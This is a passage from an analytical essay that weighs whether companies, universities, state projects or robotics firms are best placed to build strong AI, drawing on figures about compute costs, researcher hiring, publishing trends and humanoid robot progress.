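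The cost of using AI at a given level of ability has fallen even faster than the cost of training it. In November 2022, using a model at the level of GPT-3.5, which ran the first ChatGPT, cost about $20 per million tokens. Two years later it cost about 7 cents. DeepSeek still charges little. In a comparison by The Decoder, a million tokens of output cost $3.48 from its V4 Pro and $30 from OpenAI's GPT-5.5. Prices are an imperfect guide to costs, though, because a company may accept a small profit to win customers.

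DeepSeek also releases its models with open weights, so a university can download one and study it without paying for the training. Such models trail the best closed ones by less than many people expected. The estimated lag was about a year in 2024 and about three months in late 2025. However, the estimates used different methods, and developers can make the gap look smaller by training their models for the tests. In May 2026 Epoch AI still described open models such as DeepSeek's as not too far behind in quality.

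But most of the leading open models come from companies, so the Allen Institute for AI's OLMo models are better evidence of what a non-profit can do. Stanford HAI explains that the institute removed duplicated text, favoured better sources, and repeatedly trained test models to see which mixture of data worked best. A good university group could do this work on a smaller scale. The resulting small model was strong, but it scored below the companies' best models and came out after them.

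### Cheaper training helps everyone

Better training methods improve universities' models but don't help them catch up with companies that use the same methods. Suppose a university has a thousandth of a company's computing power. By Kaplan's formula, its model has a loss 1000^0.05, or 1.41, times the company's. If a new published method then makes training ten times as efficient for both, both losses fall by 11 percent, and the university's is still 1.41 times the company's. The ratio would shrink only if the method worked better on small computers than on large ones, or if the company didn't use it.

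The university can, however, eventually match the company's present model. If each year cheaper chips and better methods together quadruple what a fixed budget buys, the university closes a thousandfold gap in about five years, because 4^5 is 1,024. This is very welcome for most research, but it doesn't help the university build strong AI first, because it would reach the company's present level five years late even if the company made no further progress.

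The number of developers at the frontier could still grow. Epoch AI dates the first model trained with more than 10²⁶ operations to February 2025, and projects about 30 such models by the start of 2027 and more than 200 by the start of 2030. The first of these cost a few hundred million dollars each, so the builders will mostly be companies.

Universities would gain more from a slowdown in AI spending than from an efficient method that everybody can use. In an illustration by Epoch AI, OpenAI and Anthropic start with a fifth of the world's AI computing power and quadruple their own each year while the world's supply triples, which gives them about 80 percent of the total within five years. After that, they could not keep growing faster than the supply, and speeding up the supply enough to maintain their pace would require total AI spending to more than double every year from an already enormous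 level. If their budgets levelled off instead, cheaper chips and better methods would account for a larger part of progress. Universities would still have far less computing power, but their ideas would matter more than they do when a company can quadruple its computing power every year.

### Public computing programmes

Governments have tried to narrow the gap with shared computers for researchers, but they started well behind. In 2021 the US government's civilian agencies allocated $1.5 billion to AI, about as much as Google's parent company had spent on DeepMind alone in 2019. The European Commission planned to spend €1 billion. In Canada, academics' demand for graphics chips on the national research platform had grown 25-fold since 2013, and the platform could meet only about a fifth of it.

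The main American scheme to give academics computing time, data and software is the National AI Research Resource, or NAIRR. In January 2023 a federal task force proposed that Congress spend $2.6 billion on it over six years, or about $430 million a year. That is less than Epoch's estimate of the cost of the training run that produced Grok 4, and OpenAI's computing budget for 2026 is more than a hundred times the proposed yearly amount. The National Science Foundation opened a smaller pilot in January 2024, partly with computing time donated by companies. In August 2025 the foundation and Nvidia promised the Allen Institute $152 million to build open models for science.

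Europe has larger public supercomputers. JUPITER, which opened in Germany in September 2025, has about 24,000 Nvidia chips roughly comparable to H100s. Three months later, OpenAI was using about 70 times as much computing power. JUPITER would need about 20 months for a training run the size of Grok 4's, even if all its other users gave up their share.

The same machine could do the work of DeepSeek-V3's final training run in about five days, so a lack of chips is not the whole reason European academics have not produced such a model. They would also need a team to spend many months on experiments and data, and someone with the authority to give most of the machine to one project. Public computing centres usually divide their time among hundreds of projects, which is fairer and probably better for science as a whole, but poorly suited to building one very large model.

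In 2025 the European Commission proposed up to five "AI gigafactories" with about 100,000 advanced chips each. One of them could complete a training run the size of Grok 4's in about five months, or faster with newer chips. But the Commission wants private investors to pay for a large part of them, and companies and academics would share them. China has approved a national computing network that is also meant to serve researchers. Official figures for China's computing power include private data centres, so they do not show how much academics can use.

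### A state project

Programmes of this size could help universities make discoveries and check companies' claims, but they are far too small to let a university build a frontier model before the companies do. A government that made strong AI a national project could spend much more. The United States spends over $800 billion a year on defence and could match OpenAI's $50 billion if Congress wanted to.

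Money would then be less of an obstacle than chips and people. Stanford HAI notes that one Taiwanese company, TSMC, makes almost every leading AI chip. A government would have to buy or take chips that companies have already ordered, and it would need researchers who know how to run a frontier project. China would also face American limits on chip exports, and its own chip maker Huawei supplies only a small share of the world's AI computing power.

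The fastest course for either government would probably be to pay existing companies or take control of them. The state could then claim credit for funding strong AI, but much the same people would build it in much the same data centres. A new government laboratory could build strong AI itself if it started early enough or the companies stalled. It might hire professors and borrow university methods, as the companies do, but it would be a state programme with a goal set by the government. Its success would not count as a success for the university laboratory as people imagined it in 2000.

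## Where researchers go and what they publish

Companies need skilled people as well as chips to develop AI, and they get most of these people from universities. In 2004, 21 percent of new North American PhDs in AI went into industry. By 2020, almost 70 percent did. Such figures usually come from a yearly survey of university departments. According to Our World in Data's *Employer of new AI PhDs in the United States and Canada*, the survey counts only graduates who found work in government, academia or industry, and its response rate has ranged from 61 to 83 percent since 2004.

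The newest figures cover all of computing, not just AI. Among new American PhDs with known jobs, 60.4 percent went into industry in 2020 and 61.4 percent in 2025, according to the Computing Research Association's survey. The shift towards industry therefore seems to have levelled off in computing as a whole. The number of PhDs going into industry has probably still grown, because the 63 departments behind these figures awarded about 50 percent more computer science doctorates in 2025 than in 2020.

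The supply of new researchers may not keep growing. Those departments took in 15 percent fewer new computer science doctoral students in 2025 than the year before. At least 64 percent of new students in the wider survey came from abroad. Stanford HAI reports that the number of AI researchers and developers moving to the United States has fallen by 89 percent since 2017, including a fall of 80 percent in the last year. American universities and companies could both run short of researchers.

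Companies also hire professors. Their hiring of AI faculty rose eightfold from 2006, far faster than the number of computer science faculty grew.

### What a researcher is worth

In June 2025 Sam Altman, who runs OpenAI, said that Meta had offered some of his staff signing bonuses of $100 million. Meta's technology chief replied that only a few people in senior posts had received offers of that size. That summer The New York Times reported that Meta had hired Matt Deitke, a 24-year-old who had left his doctorate at the University of Washington, for about $250 million over four years. Few researchers earn anything like this, but universities cannot match such offers.

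Such offers make more sense next to a computing budget like OpenAI's $50 billion for 2026. If one researcher finds a way to use OpenAI's chips 1 percent more efficiently, the company saves

0.01 × $50 billion = $500 million a year

A university group that spends $1 million a year on chips saves only $10,000 from the same discovery, so an equally talented researcher is worth 50,000 times as much to the company.

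Researchers care about access to chips as well as pay. Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, told The Information in 2025 that the people he was recruiting asked for as few staff to manage and as many graphics chips as possible.

### When professors leave

In *Artificial Intelligence, Education, and Entrepreneurship* (2024), Michael Gofman and Zhao Jin studied how professors' departures affect the students who stay. They counted 211 cases between 2004 and 2018 in which an AI professor left a university, wholly or partly, for business. In 149 cases the professor took a job at a company, and in the other 62 the professor founded a start-up. Gofman and Jin then compared how many AI start-ups students from different universities later founded.

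When a university's loss of tenured professors was one standard deviation higher (roughly, a typical difference between universities), nearly 5 percent fewer of its graduates went on to found AI companies. The companies they did found also raised less early money. The departures that mattered were those four to six years before the students graduated. Departures in the last three years before graduation had no significant effect, and neither did departures of professors without tenure.

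This timing fits the idea that the students missed out on knowledge, since a professor who leaves in a student's final year may already have taught that student. Gofman and Jin also consider lost knowledge the most likely explanation. They found significant effects from the departures of deep learning professors and of professors at top universities. Their further tests made it unlikely that a problem local to a city or university caused both the departures and the shortage of founders.

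The study is about start-ups, though, and most start-ups discover nothing fundamental. A 5 percent fall is also modest. The professors may have achieved more in their new jobs than their old universities lost, and the study does not measure that.

### Do breakthroughs follow people or computers?

Companies could lead in AI because they hired talented people or because they have the computing power. If the reason is computing power, talented people move to where the chips are, and others in the same jobs would have made much the same discoveries. AlexNet fits the first explanation, because Hinton and his students built it before Google hired them, and the breakthrough attracted the money. GPT-3 fits the second, since nobody could have built it without its cluster of chips.

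Comparing researchers who moved to companies with those who stayed isn't enough to show how moving affected their work, because companies choose whom to hire. *Analyzing the Impact of Companies on AI Research Based on Publications* (Färber and Tampakis, 2023) cites earlier work which found that researchers in deep learning, and those whose papers already had more impact, were more likely to leave for industry.

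A better comparison would be between people who accepted a company's offer and equally successful people who declined a similar one. Suppose that both groups wrote two highly cited papers a year before the offer. Afterwards those who moved write five a year and those who stayed write three. The effect of moving is then

(5 − 2) − (3 − 2) = 2 papers a year

and the other extra paper would have come anyway. Economists have matched publication records to American payroll data for 42,000 AI researchers over two decades, so they can at least follow people before and after a move.

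Even this would not separate the effect of chips from the effects of pay and better colleagues, because all three come with the same job. A public computing centre could isolate the effect of chips by allocating computer time by lottery among good applicants and following both the winners and the losers. Researchers could study the effect of people by looking at laboratories that unexpectedly lost a leading researcher but kept the same computers.

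Without such evidence, talent and computing power seem most likely to multiply each other. Universities have many excellent researchers but build hardly any frontier models. Chips alone don't secure the lead either, since xAI had enough to rent a data centre to Anthropic. If the two multiply, it makes little sense to ask what share of a breakthrough is due to each. It still matters which organisations have plenty of both, and in 2026 those are a few companies.

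### Why companies publish

Companies published a great deal of AI research in the 2010s, although by Arrow's reasoning a company should keep its discoveries to itself. Klinger, Mateos-Garcia and Stathoulopoulos (2020) found in *A narrowing of AI research?* that companies accounted for around 10 percent of the institutions taking part in AI papers, ten times their share in other fields that use the same online archive.

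Companies let researchers publish partly because it helps with recruitment. People who have spent years at a university usually want to keep publishing under their own names, and a company that forbids it has to offer them something else.

The economists Wesley Cohen and Daniel Levinthal gave another reason for companies to do research, in papers of 1989 and 1990. They argued that a firm needs researchers of its own to recognise, understand and apply what outsiders discover. They called this ability "absorptive capacity". Put simply,

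useful knowledge = own results + absorptive capacity × outside results

Suppose outside research is worth 100 to a firm that could use all of it. A firm without a laboratory can use 5 percent, which is worth 5. A laboratory costs 10 and produces results worth 8. Its staff can also read the outside papers and repeat the experiments, which raises the share of outside research the firm can use, its absorptive capacity, to 30 percent. The firm now has 8 + 30 = 38 instead of 5, a gain of 33 for a cost of 10. A company may therefore do more basic research than one would expect from the value of its own results.

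This explains why companies do research, but not why they publish it. Publishing helps them absorb outside research because researchers elsewhere are more willing to discuss unfinished work with people who share their own. It can also bring in outside help. Zhao, Zhao and Zhang (2026) point out in *Exploring Novelty Differences between Industry and Academia* that a company that releases its tools attracts developers, who then do part of the maintenance.

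Klinger and colleagues add two reasons why companies lost little by being open about their research. A method for learning from data is most useful to a company that already has the data, so rivals without it gain less from reading about the method. The technology giants also worked in neighbouring markets and did not compete directly, so it did Google little harm if a company with a different business copied its better method for recognising photographs.

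The second condition no longer holds. Since ChatGPT, OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and others have sold much the same product to the same customers. In its 2023 technical report on GPT-4, OpenAI withheld the model's design and training method, citing competition and safety. The Financial Times reported in April 2025 that Google DeepMind had begun delaying some generative AI papers by six months. According to Stanford HAI, about half of notable models came with open training code in 2020, but only four had fully open-source code in 2025. Companies can also now recruit researchers with enormous salaries and large computers, so they have less need to offer the freedom to publish.

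### What the paper counts leave out

Universities still write most AI papers. In Stanford HAI's count of papers with known affiliations, academia produced 68.1 percent of them in 2024, government institutions 12.4 percent and industry 11.5 percent. Industry's share of the 100 most cited AI papers fell from 19 for 2022 to six for 2024, even as it built almost all the notable models.

These figures count only published work, so the drop in companies' numbers doesn't necessarily mean that they have stopped discovering much. If companies had as many important ideas in 2024 as in 2022 but published only a third as many of them, their number would fall from 19 to about six. Companies also became much more secretive during the two years when their number fell.

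The six papers also seem not to include joint work with universities. Google appeared on seven of the 100 most cited papers of 2024, as many as Stanford, and Microsoft appeared on five. The list always has 100 papers, so industry can lose places when other authors gain them. Papers with Chinese authors rose from 34 on the 2023 list to 41 on the 2024 list. The 2024 list may still change, because two years is a short time for papers to collect citations.

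When companies do publish, their papers tend to be highly cited. Liang, Zhuang and colleagues (2024), in *The complementary contributions of academia and industry to AI research*, analysed hundreds of thousands of conference papers from 1995 to 2020. Among papers from 2015, those by company teams were 74 percent more likely than those by university teams to be in the most cited tenth five years later. Company teams kept an advantage after the researchers allowed for field, team size, seniority and prestige.

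Färber and Tampakis likewise found that papers with a company author received significantly more citations and more attention online. They mention an earlier study of 15,000 papers from 2004 to 2016 that found no such advantage. Both results may be right, because citations to company papers rose considerably in the 2010s.

Citations measure influence more than discovery. A paper from a famous company gets more attention, and if a paper comes with useful software, people who use the software cite it. The evidence therefore does not show that companies discover more than universities. It is good reason to think that companies' published work was important, but it provides almost no basis for judging how much they have discovered since they began to publish less.

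### Is company research narrower?

Companies may be good at improving one approach while neglecting others. Klinger and colleagues tested this on AI papers posted online up to August 2020. A program sorted the words in the papers' summaries into more than 550 topics, and the researchers then measured how varied the mixture of topics was. One of their measures adds up the squares of the topics' shares, which can be turned into a score for diversity:

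diversity = 1 − sum of (share of each topic)²

If a laboratory divides its work equally among four topics, its score is 1 − 4 × 0.25² = 0.75. If it puts 70 percent into one topic and 10 percent into each of the other three, its score is 0.48. Other measures also accounted for how different the topics were.

Larger collections of papers tend to cover more topics, so the researchers repeatedly compared random samples of 1,000 papers with a company author and 1,000 without. The company samples were less varied on every measure. Companies concentrated on language, vision, product recommendation and the hardware for deep learning. They published less on health, the ethics of AI and methods outside deep learning. Färber and Tampakis also found that academics covered more subjects, including theory and knowledge representation.

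The evidence is weaker for individual organisations. When Klinger and colleagues compared 188 of them, adjusting for how many papers each had written, companies' research usually appeared narrower, but 13 of the 18 estimates were consistent with no difference. MIT, Stanford, Berkeley and Carnegie Mellon were among the narrowest organisations, along with Google and Microsoft, though these estimates also had wide margins of error. The four universities often work with companies, and smaller universities in other countries may do more to sustain unusual approaches.

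The variety of AI research grew strongly after 2012, even as companies moved into the field and took up deep learning, but it stopped growing around 2017.

Later researchers looked at novelty instead of the range of topics. A common measure of novelty is how unusual a paper's combination of cited sources is. Liang and colleagues found that, by this measure, the typical university paper of 2020 was 2.8 times as unusual as the typical company paper. Papers written jointly by universities and companies received the most citations but were less novel than papers by universities alone. Zhao and colleagues measured how far apart in meaning the methods, tools, datasets and metrics in a document were. They studied 17,783 papers and 25,305 American patents on language processing from 2000 to 2022, and also found academia more novel, especially in patents.

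An unusual combination is not necessarily a good idea. A paper that replaced the standard network design but cited only the usual work on translation would still look conventional by the first measure. Variety can also have bad causes, and Klinger and colleagues admit that some academics may stick to older methods out of habit or because they lack the skills or computers for newer ones.

Who builds strong AI first depends mostly on whether the present approach is enough. If it is, companies will get there sooner because they concentrate on it, and the wider range of university research will make little difference. If a new idea is needed, it is more likely to come from someone working on an unfashionable topic, quite possibly at a university where few companies recruit. Even then, a company could read the paper and hire its author.

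### AI systems as researchers

AI companies now use their own models to write code and run experiments. If these models could replace scarce researchers, an organisation could do more research just by running more chips, and the advantage would move to whoever owns the computers.

Suppose a company has 1,000 researchers and a university group has 50, a ratio of 20 to 1. Then an AI system appears that does a researcher's work on ten chips. The company sets aside 100,000 chips and gains the equivalent of 10,000 researchers, while the university uses all of its 800 chips and gains 80. The ratio is now

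11,000 / 130 ≈ 85 to 1

As people matter less, the company's advantage approaches the ratio of their chips, 125 to 1. This example probably understates the advantage, because experiments also need chips.

The companies' own figures suggest that this has begun. In *When AI builds itself* (2026), Anthropic reports that its model Claude wrote more than 80 percent of the code the company added to its software in May 2026, up from a few percent before February 2025. Anthropic later reported that Claude "leads" 26 percent of its AI research and development, up from less than 1 percent six months earlier. People still supervise this work, and Anthropic used its own models to make the ratings. In *Research acceleration* (2026), OpenAI claims to have an "automated research intern", a system that can do well-defined tasks a skilled researcher would need a few days to finish. According to Help Net Security,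 people still had to step in during more than half of the successful tasks that lasted four to eight hours.

Independent checks are less impressive, and AI can write most of the code without doing most of the work. The economists Demirer, Musolff and Yang found that AI raised programmers' coding activity by up to 180 percent but the number of software releases by only 30 percent, according to MIT Sloan (2026). In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis and colleagues (2026) gave AI agents the research questions of two unpublished papers. The agents did all of the engineering, but the papers' authors rejected both results. These are only two cases, and companies have since released stronger models. But they suggest that in mid-2026 AI systems were better at carrying out research than at judging its quality, so experienced researchers were still scarce and valuable.

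Universities can rent AI systems too. In theory and mathematics, where experiments need few chips, a professor with three students might gain more from them than a company that already employs hundreds of specialists. But a company that builds these systems can use its newest one for its own research before selling access, and it sets the price.

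## Whether general AI needs a body

Robot sales did not pay for general AI, but robotics could still be where it comes from if a machine can't become generally intelligent without physical experience. People who say that AI needs a body may mean any of three things:

| Claim | What a developer would need |
|---|---|
| A system has to act in the physical world to learn general intelligence | Robots, from early in its training |
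| A system has to learn from sights and sounds as well as text | Video and other recordings, but no robot |
| A system is not generally intelligent unless it can do physical work | A robot to control, perhaps only at the end |

Robot builders would be the natural source of strong AI only if an AI had to learn by acting in the world, the idea behind Brooks's robot Cog. Whether general AI must also be able to do physical work, such as plumbing, is partly a matter of definition.

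Yann LeCun sounds like a defender of bodies, but his argument is about what AI should learn from. At a lecture reported in Brown University's *In lecture at Brown, Yann LeCun discusses a new approach to AI* (2026), he called today's systems "completely helpless when it comes to the physical world". He wants to replace language models with world models, which predict the result of an action:

next state = world model (current state, action)

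A robot with a good world model could compare pushing a glass with lifting it, predict that pushing would knock it off the table, and lift it. LeCun would train such models on video, audio and scientific data, none of which requires owning a robot. His company, AMI Labs, has raised over $1 billion. According to Gamble, in *AI for the Real World*, its stated focus is industrial process control, which is very different from building humanoid robots.

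LeCun also argues that a child learns more about the world by watching it than the biggest chatbot learns from all the text online, as reported by Dina (2026), in *A toddler beats ChatGPT*. Some rough arithmetic shows why this is plausible. A four-year-old has been awake for about 16,000 hours. If the eyes send the brain 2 million bytes a second, the child has received

16,000 × 3,600 × 2 million ≈ 115 trillion bytes

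A language model trained on 20 trillion tokens of four bytes each receives 80 trillion bytes. But the number of bytes is a poor measure of how much there is to learn. Two successive glimpses of a kitchen are nearly identical, while a page of text contains what somebody thought was worth writing down. Children born blind receive far less data and still grow up to be as intelligent as anyone else.

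### Learning by watching

Demis Hassabis used to think that AI might need a body. In Lex Fridman Podcast's *Transcript for Demis Hassabis*, recorded in 2025, he says that five or ten years earlier he would have expected a system to need a robot, or at least simulated actions, to understand that a glass pushed off a table may shatter. He changed his mind because Google's video generator Veo 3, which was trained on videos, produces fairly realistic liquids and materials. He now thinks a system can learn intuitive physics "through passive observation".

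Veo 3 is good evidence that a system can learn a lot from watching video, but a clip can look right without being accurate enough to guide a hand. Hassabis was describing eight-second clips that look convincing at a glance. Videos also mostly show what people chose to do. People usually pick up a full glass carefully, so a system that only watches will seldom see what happens when the grip is slightly too loose. A robot can learn this by trying a looser grip.

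In a 1963 experiment, the psychologists Richard Held and Alan Hein put pairs of kittens in a small carousel. One kitten walked and pulled the other around in a basket, so both saw much the same things. The walking kittens learned to avoid a drop and to put out a paw when a surface came near. The carried kittens did not, but they caught up after about two days of moving freely. This suggests that an animal has to move to learn to use its body, but can learn late and quickly if it has already seen a good deal. The experiment provides little evidence about reasoning or language.

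Language models are the best evidence that abstract abilities do not require a body. Brooks, who criticised the "brain-in-a-box" in 1993, concedes in *Why Today's Humanoids Won't Learn Dexterity* (2025) that they became fluent and could answer general questions without the real-world experience that everyone had expected them to need. By 2026 the leading models could also write software and prove theorems. LeCun still calls the approach a dead end, and in July 2026 he said that language models were "completely useless" for signals such as video and industrial sensor readings (French Tech Journal, *LeCun at RAISE*, 2026). He may be right about the physical world, but language models have already learned much of what people once thought required a body.

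Founders of robot companies can make a commercial case for humanoids without claiming that intelligence needs a body. Brett Adcock, who runs the American company Figure, argues that the world could have either millions of specialised robots or one humanoid that does millions of tasks. Elon Musk has said that Tesla's humanoid, Optimus, could bring in $30 trillion in revenue. Both could be right even if general AI comes from somewhere else.

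### The humanoids of 2026

Counts of humanoid robots vary widely. Smart Analytics Global, a research firm, put worldwide shipments at about 19,100 in the first half of 2026, up from 5,100 a year earlier (WAM, *China humanoid makers hold 97% of global shipments, report says*, 2026). Counterpoint Research counted more than 22,000. A Chinese industry alliance claimed over 30,000 for Chinese makers alone (ChinaTechNews, *Humanoid Robot Shipments Surge in China*, 2026). *China's H1 humanoid robot shipments top 40,000 units* (Tao and Zhang, 2026) cites another Chinese report that put the figure above 40,000.

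Counts of humanoids differ partly because people disagree about what a humanoid is. By Counterpoint's count, AgiBot of Shanghai shipped about 9,700 and Unitree of Hangzhou more than 7,000. Unitree complains that AgiBot includes robots with a human-shaped torso on wheels, according to El Diario Web's *Se triplicaron los envíos de robots humanoides en un año* (2026). China is far ahead in every count. Tesla had almost 5 percent of the 16,000 humanoids that Counterpoint counted for 2025, according to Mreža's *Globalne instalacije humanoidnih robota dosegle su 16.000 jedinica* (2026), or roughly 800 robots.

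Investors are enthusiastic about humanoid robots. Figure announced in September 2025 that it had raised more than $1 billion at a valuation of $39 billion, and El Diario Web reported in August 2026 that Unitree had just made a spectacular stock market debut. But $1 billion is a fiftieth of what OpenAI has committed to spending on computing in 2026.

Most of the robots do not work in factories. Counterpoint found that 33.6 percent went into entertainment, 27 percent into research and producing training data, 19 percent into guiding visitors, 12.8 percent into manufacturing and 4.9 percent into logistics. Smart Analytics Global says that industrial and commercial uses made up over 70 percent. The two may agree if "commercial" includes dancing at trade fairs and greeting visitors, since Counterpoint's figures for everything except data and research also add up to about 70 percent. On Counterpoint's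 figures, fewer than 4,000 of the 22,000 robots went to factories and warehouses, while about 6,000 went to people trying to improve robots, so much of the current market still depends on the hope that another will develop later.

Figure's robot at a BMW plant in South Carolina is one of the best-documented cases of a humanoid robot doing factory work. Stanford HAI reports that over 11 months it ran for more than 1,250 hours and loaded more than 90,000 parts for over 30,000 vehicles. That is about one part every 50 seconds, for about 26 hours a week. The work is useful, but it consists of repeating one short task, and factories have used robot arms for such tasks since the 1960s. Stanford HAI adds that most companies describe intended uses for their robots instead of providing verified operational data.

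Homes are harder. The Norwegian company 1X offers its household robot NEO for about $20,000 or $499 a month. When a Wall Street Journal reporter tried NEO in October 2025, a person controlled it remotely in every task she saw. It took about five minutes to put three items in a dishwasher. Remote operators can help a company start selling robots before its AI is ready, but the customer is then paying for a robot that relies on human intelligence.

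### How a web-trained model moves an arm

Robot developers now often start with a vision-language-action model, which turns camera images and an instruction into movements. Google DeepMind's RT-2, from 2023, was the first well-known one. Developers build such a model in five steps:

1. They train a language model on text and connect it to a network that turns pictures into lists of numbers, much like the lists that represent words. They train the combination on pictures and text from the web until it can answer a question such as "What is next to the cup?"
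2. They record demonstrations. A person steers a robot through a task, and the computer saves the instruction, the camera images and every movement.
3. They write the movements as text. RT-2 divides each kind of movement into 256 steps. If the hand can move up to 10 centimetres left or right at a time, each step is about 0.08 centimetres, and moving 5 centimetres to the right becomes the number 192. Other numbers represent the hand's remaining directions, its rotation and the opening of the gripper.
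4. They train the model further on these demonstrations, mixed with pictures and text from the web so that it does not forget what it knew. It still predicts the next token, but some of the tokens are now movements.
5. They connect it to a robot. The model receives an image and an instruction and writes a few numbers. The robot moves, the camera takes a new image, and the cycle repeats.

RT-2 learned from the same robot demonstrations as its predecessor, RT-1. Google had collected about 130,000 demonstrations with 13 robots over 17 months. The main difference was that RT-2 was built on a large model trained on web data. The two did about equally well on tasks like those in the demonstrations. With unfamiliar objects, backgrounds and surroundings, Google DeepMind reported that RT-2 succeeded 62 percent of the time and RT-1 32 percent. When asked for an extinct animal, RT-2 could pick up a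 toy dinosaur, although no demonstration had taught it what "extinct" means.

RT-2 did not learn new movements from web data, though. It could use a familiar grasp on a new object, but it could not learn to tie a knot from text about knots.

Later models make robots move faster and more smoothly. RT-2's largest version produced only one to three movements a second. π0, a model from the American start-up Physical Intelligence, has an added smaller network that produces up to 50 movements a second without writing them as text. Nvidia's GR00T N1, from March 2025, has a similar design, in which a vision-language model interprets the scene ten times a second and a faster network controls the motors.

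Google DeepMind built Gemini Robotics, also from March 2025, on its general model Gemini 2.0. The company reported that the new model did more than twice as well as other leading vision-language-action models on a test with unfamiliar objects, instructions and surroundings. The next month Physical Intelligence showed π0.5 tidying kitchens and bedrooms in homes that were not in its training data. In November Physical Intelligence used reinforcement learning to improve a newer version through practice. It reported that the model could make espresso for 13 hours and that practice had more than doubled its output on some difficult tasks.

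The companies ran all of these tests themselves, and results on a shared test were weaker. In the 2025 BEHAVIOR Challenge, teams competed on long household tasks in simulated homes. Stanford HAI reports that the best team completed only 12.4 percent of the tasks. With partial credit, it scored about 26 percent. The best program on RLBench, another simulated test, succeeded 89.4 percent of the time, but RLBench's tasks are short, such as stacking objects. The newest robot models may do better, but long tasks are still a weak point. El Diario Web reports that the industry is now combining vision-language-action models with world models, partly so that robots can anticipate how a long task will develop.

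### Which way the benefits flow

Robotics gains from general AI. *RT-2* (2023) concludes that its approach shows the promise of "robotics directly benefiting from better vision-language models". Even Physical Intelligence, which works only on robots, built π0 on a small open vision-language model from Google.

If a body were essential for general intelligence, one would also expect physical training to improve other abilities. Learning to stack dishes might make a model better at geometry, or at following a story about a crowded kitchen. A fair test would train two models with the same computing power, giving one robot data and the other the same amount of ordinary video or text. If the robot-trained model then scored 74 and the other 70 on questions unrelated to robots, the 4-point difference would be evidence that physical experience helps. Comparing the robot-trained model with one that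 had received less training would not be enough.

PaLM-E, a 2023 Google model used in one version of RT-2, came fairly close to such a test. Google took language models of different sizes and trained them on pictures and robot tasks. Training on everything together made the model considerably better at the robot tasks. But the smallest version lost about 87 percent of its measured ability to generate language, while the largest lost about 4 percent. Most of the added data was ordinary pictures and text, so robot data can't account for the whole loss. The result suggests that a large model can learn to guide a robot without losing much of its language ability, but it gives no evidence that guiding a robot improves that ability.

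### A gap of 100,000 years

Robot data is also scarce. In *Closing the 100,000 Year “Data Gap” in Robotics* (2025), the Berkeley roboticist Ken Goldberg estimates that a person would need about 100,000 years to read or view the training data of a large vision-language model. The figure is easy to check for text. Someone who read 250 words a minute without sleeping would read 131 million words a year, or 13 trillion in 100,000 years, which is about the amount of text used to train DeepSeek-V3.

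The largest robot dataset that Goldberg knew of contained about one year of data. Training a robot requires recordings that combine video with the exact movements of its motors, and hardly anybody had a reason to make these before. He concludes, half-jokingly, that at current rates a general-purpose robot is 100,000 years away.

He doubts that the obvious shortcuts, video and simulation, will close the gap soon. YouTube contains about 35,000 years of video, but flat images do not show precisely how fingers move in three dimensions. Simulation works well for flying, walking and even backflips, but badly for handling objects, because friction and small changes of shape are hard to calculate. An error of less than a millimetre can make a robot drop a glass.

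Many people in the industry are more optimistic. The Robot Report names Musk and Nvidia's Jensen Huang among those who think that an approach like the one behind chatbots will produce humanoid surgeons, factory workers or butlers within a few years. Companies are certainly collecting data faster than before. AgiBot has about 100 humanoids that people operate remotely for up to 17 hours a day, according to Stanford HAI. At full use they would record

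100 × 17 / 24 ≈ 71 years of data a year

In November 2025 the start-up Generalist reported that it had 270,000 hours of data, or about 31 years, and was adding 10,000 hours a week. Nvidia generated 6,500 hours of simulated demonstrations for GR00T N1 in 11 hours, and said adding them to real data improved results by 40 percent. So simulation helps robots learn to handle objects, even if it can't replace practice.

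A constant rate is also a pessimistic assumption. If companies collected one year of data this year and doubled the amount every year, they would pass 100,000 years in the seventeenth year. Goldberg expects this kind of growth. He recommends combining AI with conventional engineering so that robots are soon reliable enough to do paid work and can collect data as they work. Ambi Robotics, which he co-founded, has collected 22 years of data in four years by sorting over 100 million packages. He has an interest in recommending this approach, but the company's robots are already doing the work.

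A robot also probably doesn't need 100,000 years of data. People learn physical skills within a lifetime, so the figure is not a minimum. It reflects how much data present methods have used for language and pictures. A vision-language-action model such as π0 starts with much of the knowledge from that data, and π0 could fold laundry after training on about 10,000 hours of robot data, a little over a year. But nobody knows how much more data it would need to handle almost any object in almost any home. Goldberg's number is evidence that robotics lacks the huge, ready-made collection of data that language models had, but we can't use it to predict when that will stop mattering.

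### Brooks on touch

Brooks thinks many companies are collecting the wrong kind of data. He argues that a humanoid makes sense only if it can use its hands nearly as well as a person, and that this depends on touch. Tesla and Figure have relied mainly on videos of people doing tasks, which show where the fingers go but don't record touch.

His evidence comes partly from Roland Johansson's laboratory at Umeå University in Sweden. A woman takes a match from a box and lights it in seven seconds. After an anaesthetic numbs her fingertips, she fumbles and takes four times as long. The hairless skin of a hand has about 17,000 touch receptors, including around 1,000 at each fingertip. Researchers have found 15 families of nerve cells involved in touch, including some that detect the tiny vibrations of an object starting to slip.

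Learning from huge amounts of data has already worked for speech, pictures and text, which supporters of training robots on video can cite as evidence. Brooks answers that engineers first had to put each kind of data into a suitable form. Speech programs cut sound into short pieces and separate its frequencies, much as telephone engineers learned to do. Image networks apply sliding filters, and language models split text into tokens. People have long recorded sound, pictures and writing, but they have no comparable way to record and replay touch. Brooks also suspects that robots are learning the wrong thing. They learn to turn each sensation directly into a movement, whereas people seem to follow a plan and use touch to adjust it. He expects the first profitable humanoid with even minimal dexterity to be more than ten years away.

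The match-lighting example supports his argument less than he suggests. The woman still lit a match with numb fingertips, and a robot that takes 28 seconds instead of seven could be worth having if it worked all night. But she could feel the rest of her hand and the forces in her muscles, so she had more sensory information than a robot with only cameras. For over two decades, surgeons also did delicate work mostly by sight, using da Vinci robots that gave them almost no sense of touch. They had, however, spent a lifetime learning how objects feel.

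Companies have also begun to add touch sensors to their robots. Two weeks after Brooks published his essay, Figure introduced a robot and said its fingertips could detect the weight of a paper clip. Germany's Neura Robotics gives its humanoid an artificial skin, according to Stanford HAI. Both companies evidently agree that cameras are not enough, though their sensors are much simpler than human skin.

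Brooks also points to a list of fifteen chores that his colleague Benjie Holson proposed as an Olympics for humanoids, such as hanging up a shirt with one sleeve inside out. In December 2025 Physical Intelligence reported that its robots, using simple two-fingered grippers, had done several of them, including washing a greasy pan and making a peanut butter sandwich, and had succeeded in about half of their attempts. This is faster progress than Brooks's essay suggests, but the robots are still far less reliable than a household would want, and the company had to train its model separately for each chore. Brooks's warning about humanlike hands may hold even if his doubts about learning from demonstrations prove too strong. He also sells wheeled warehouse robots, which compete with humanoids for investors' money.

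### Robots as customers

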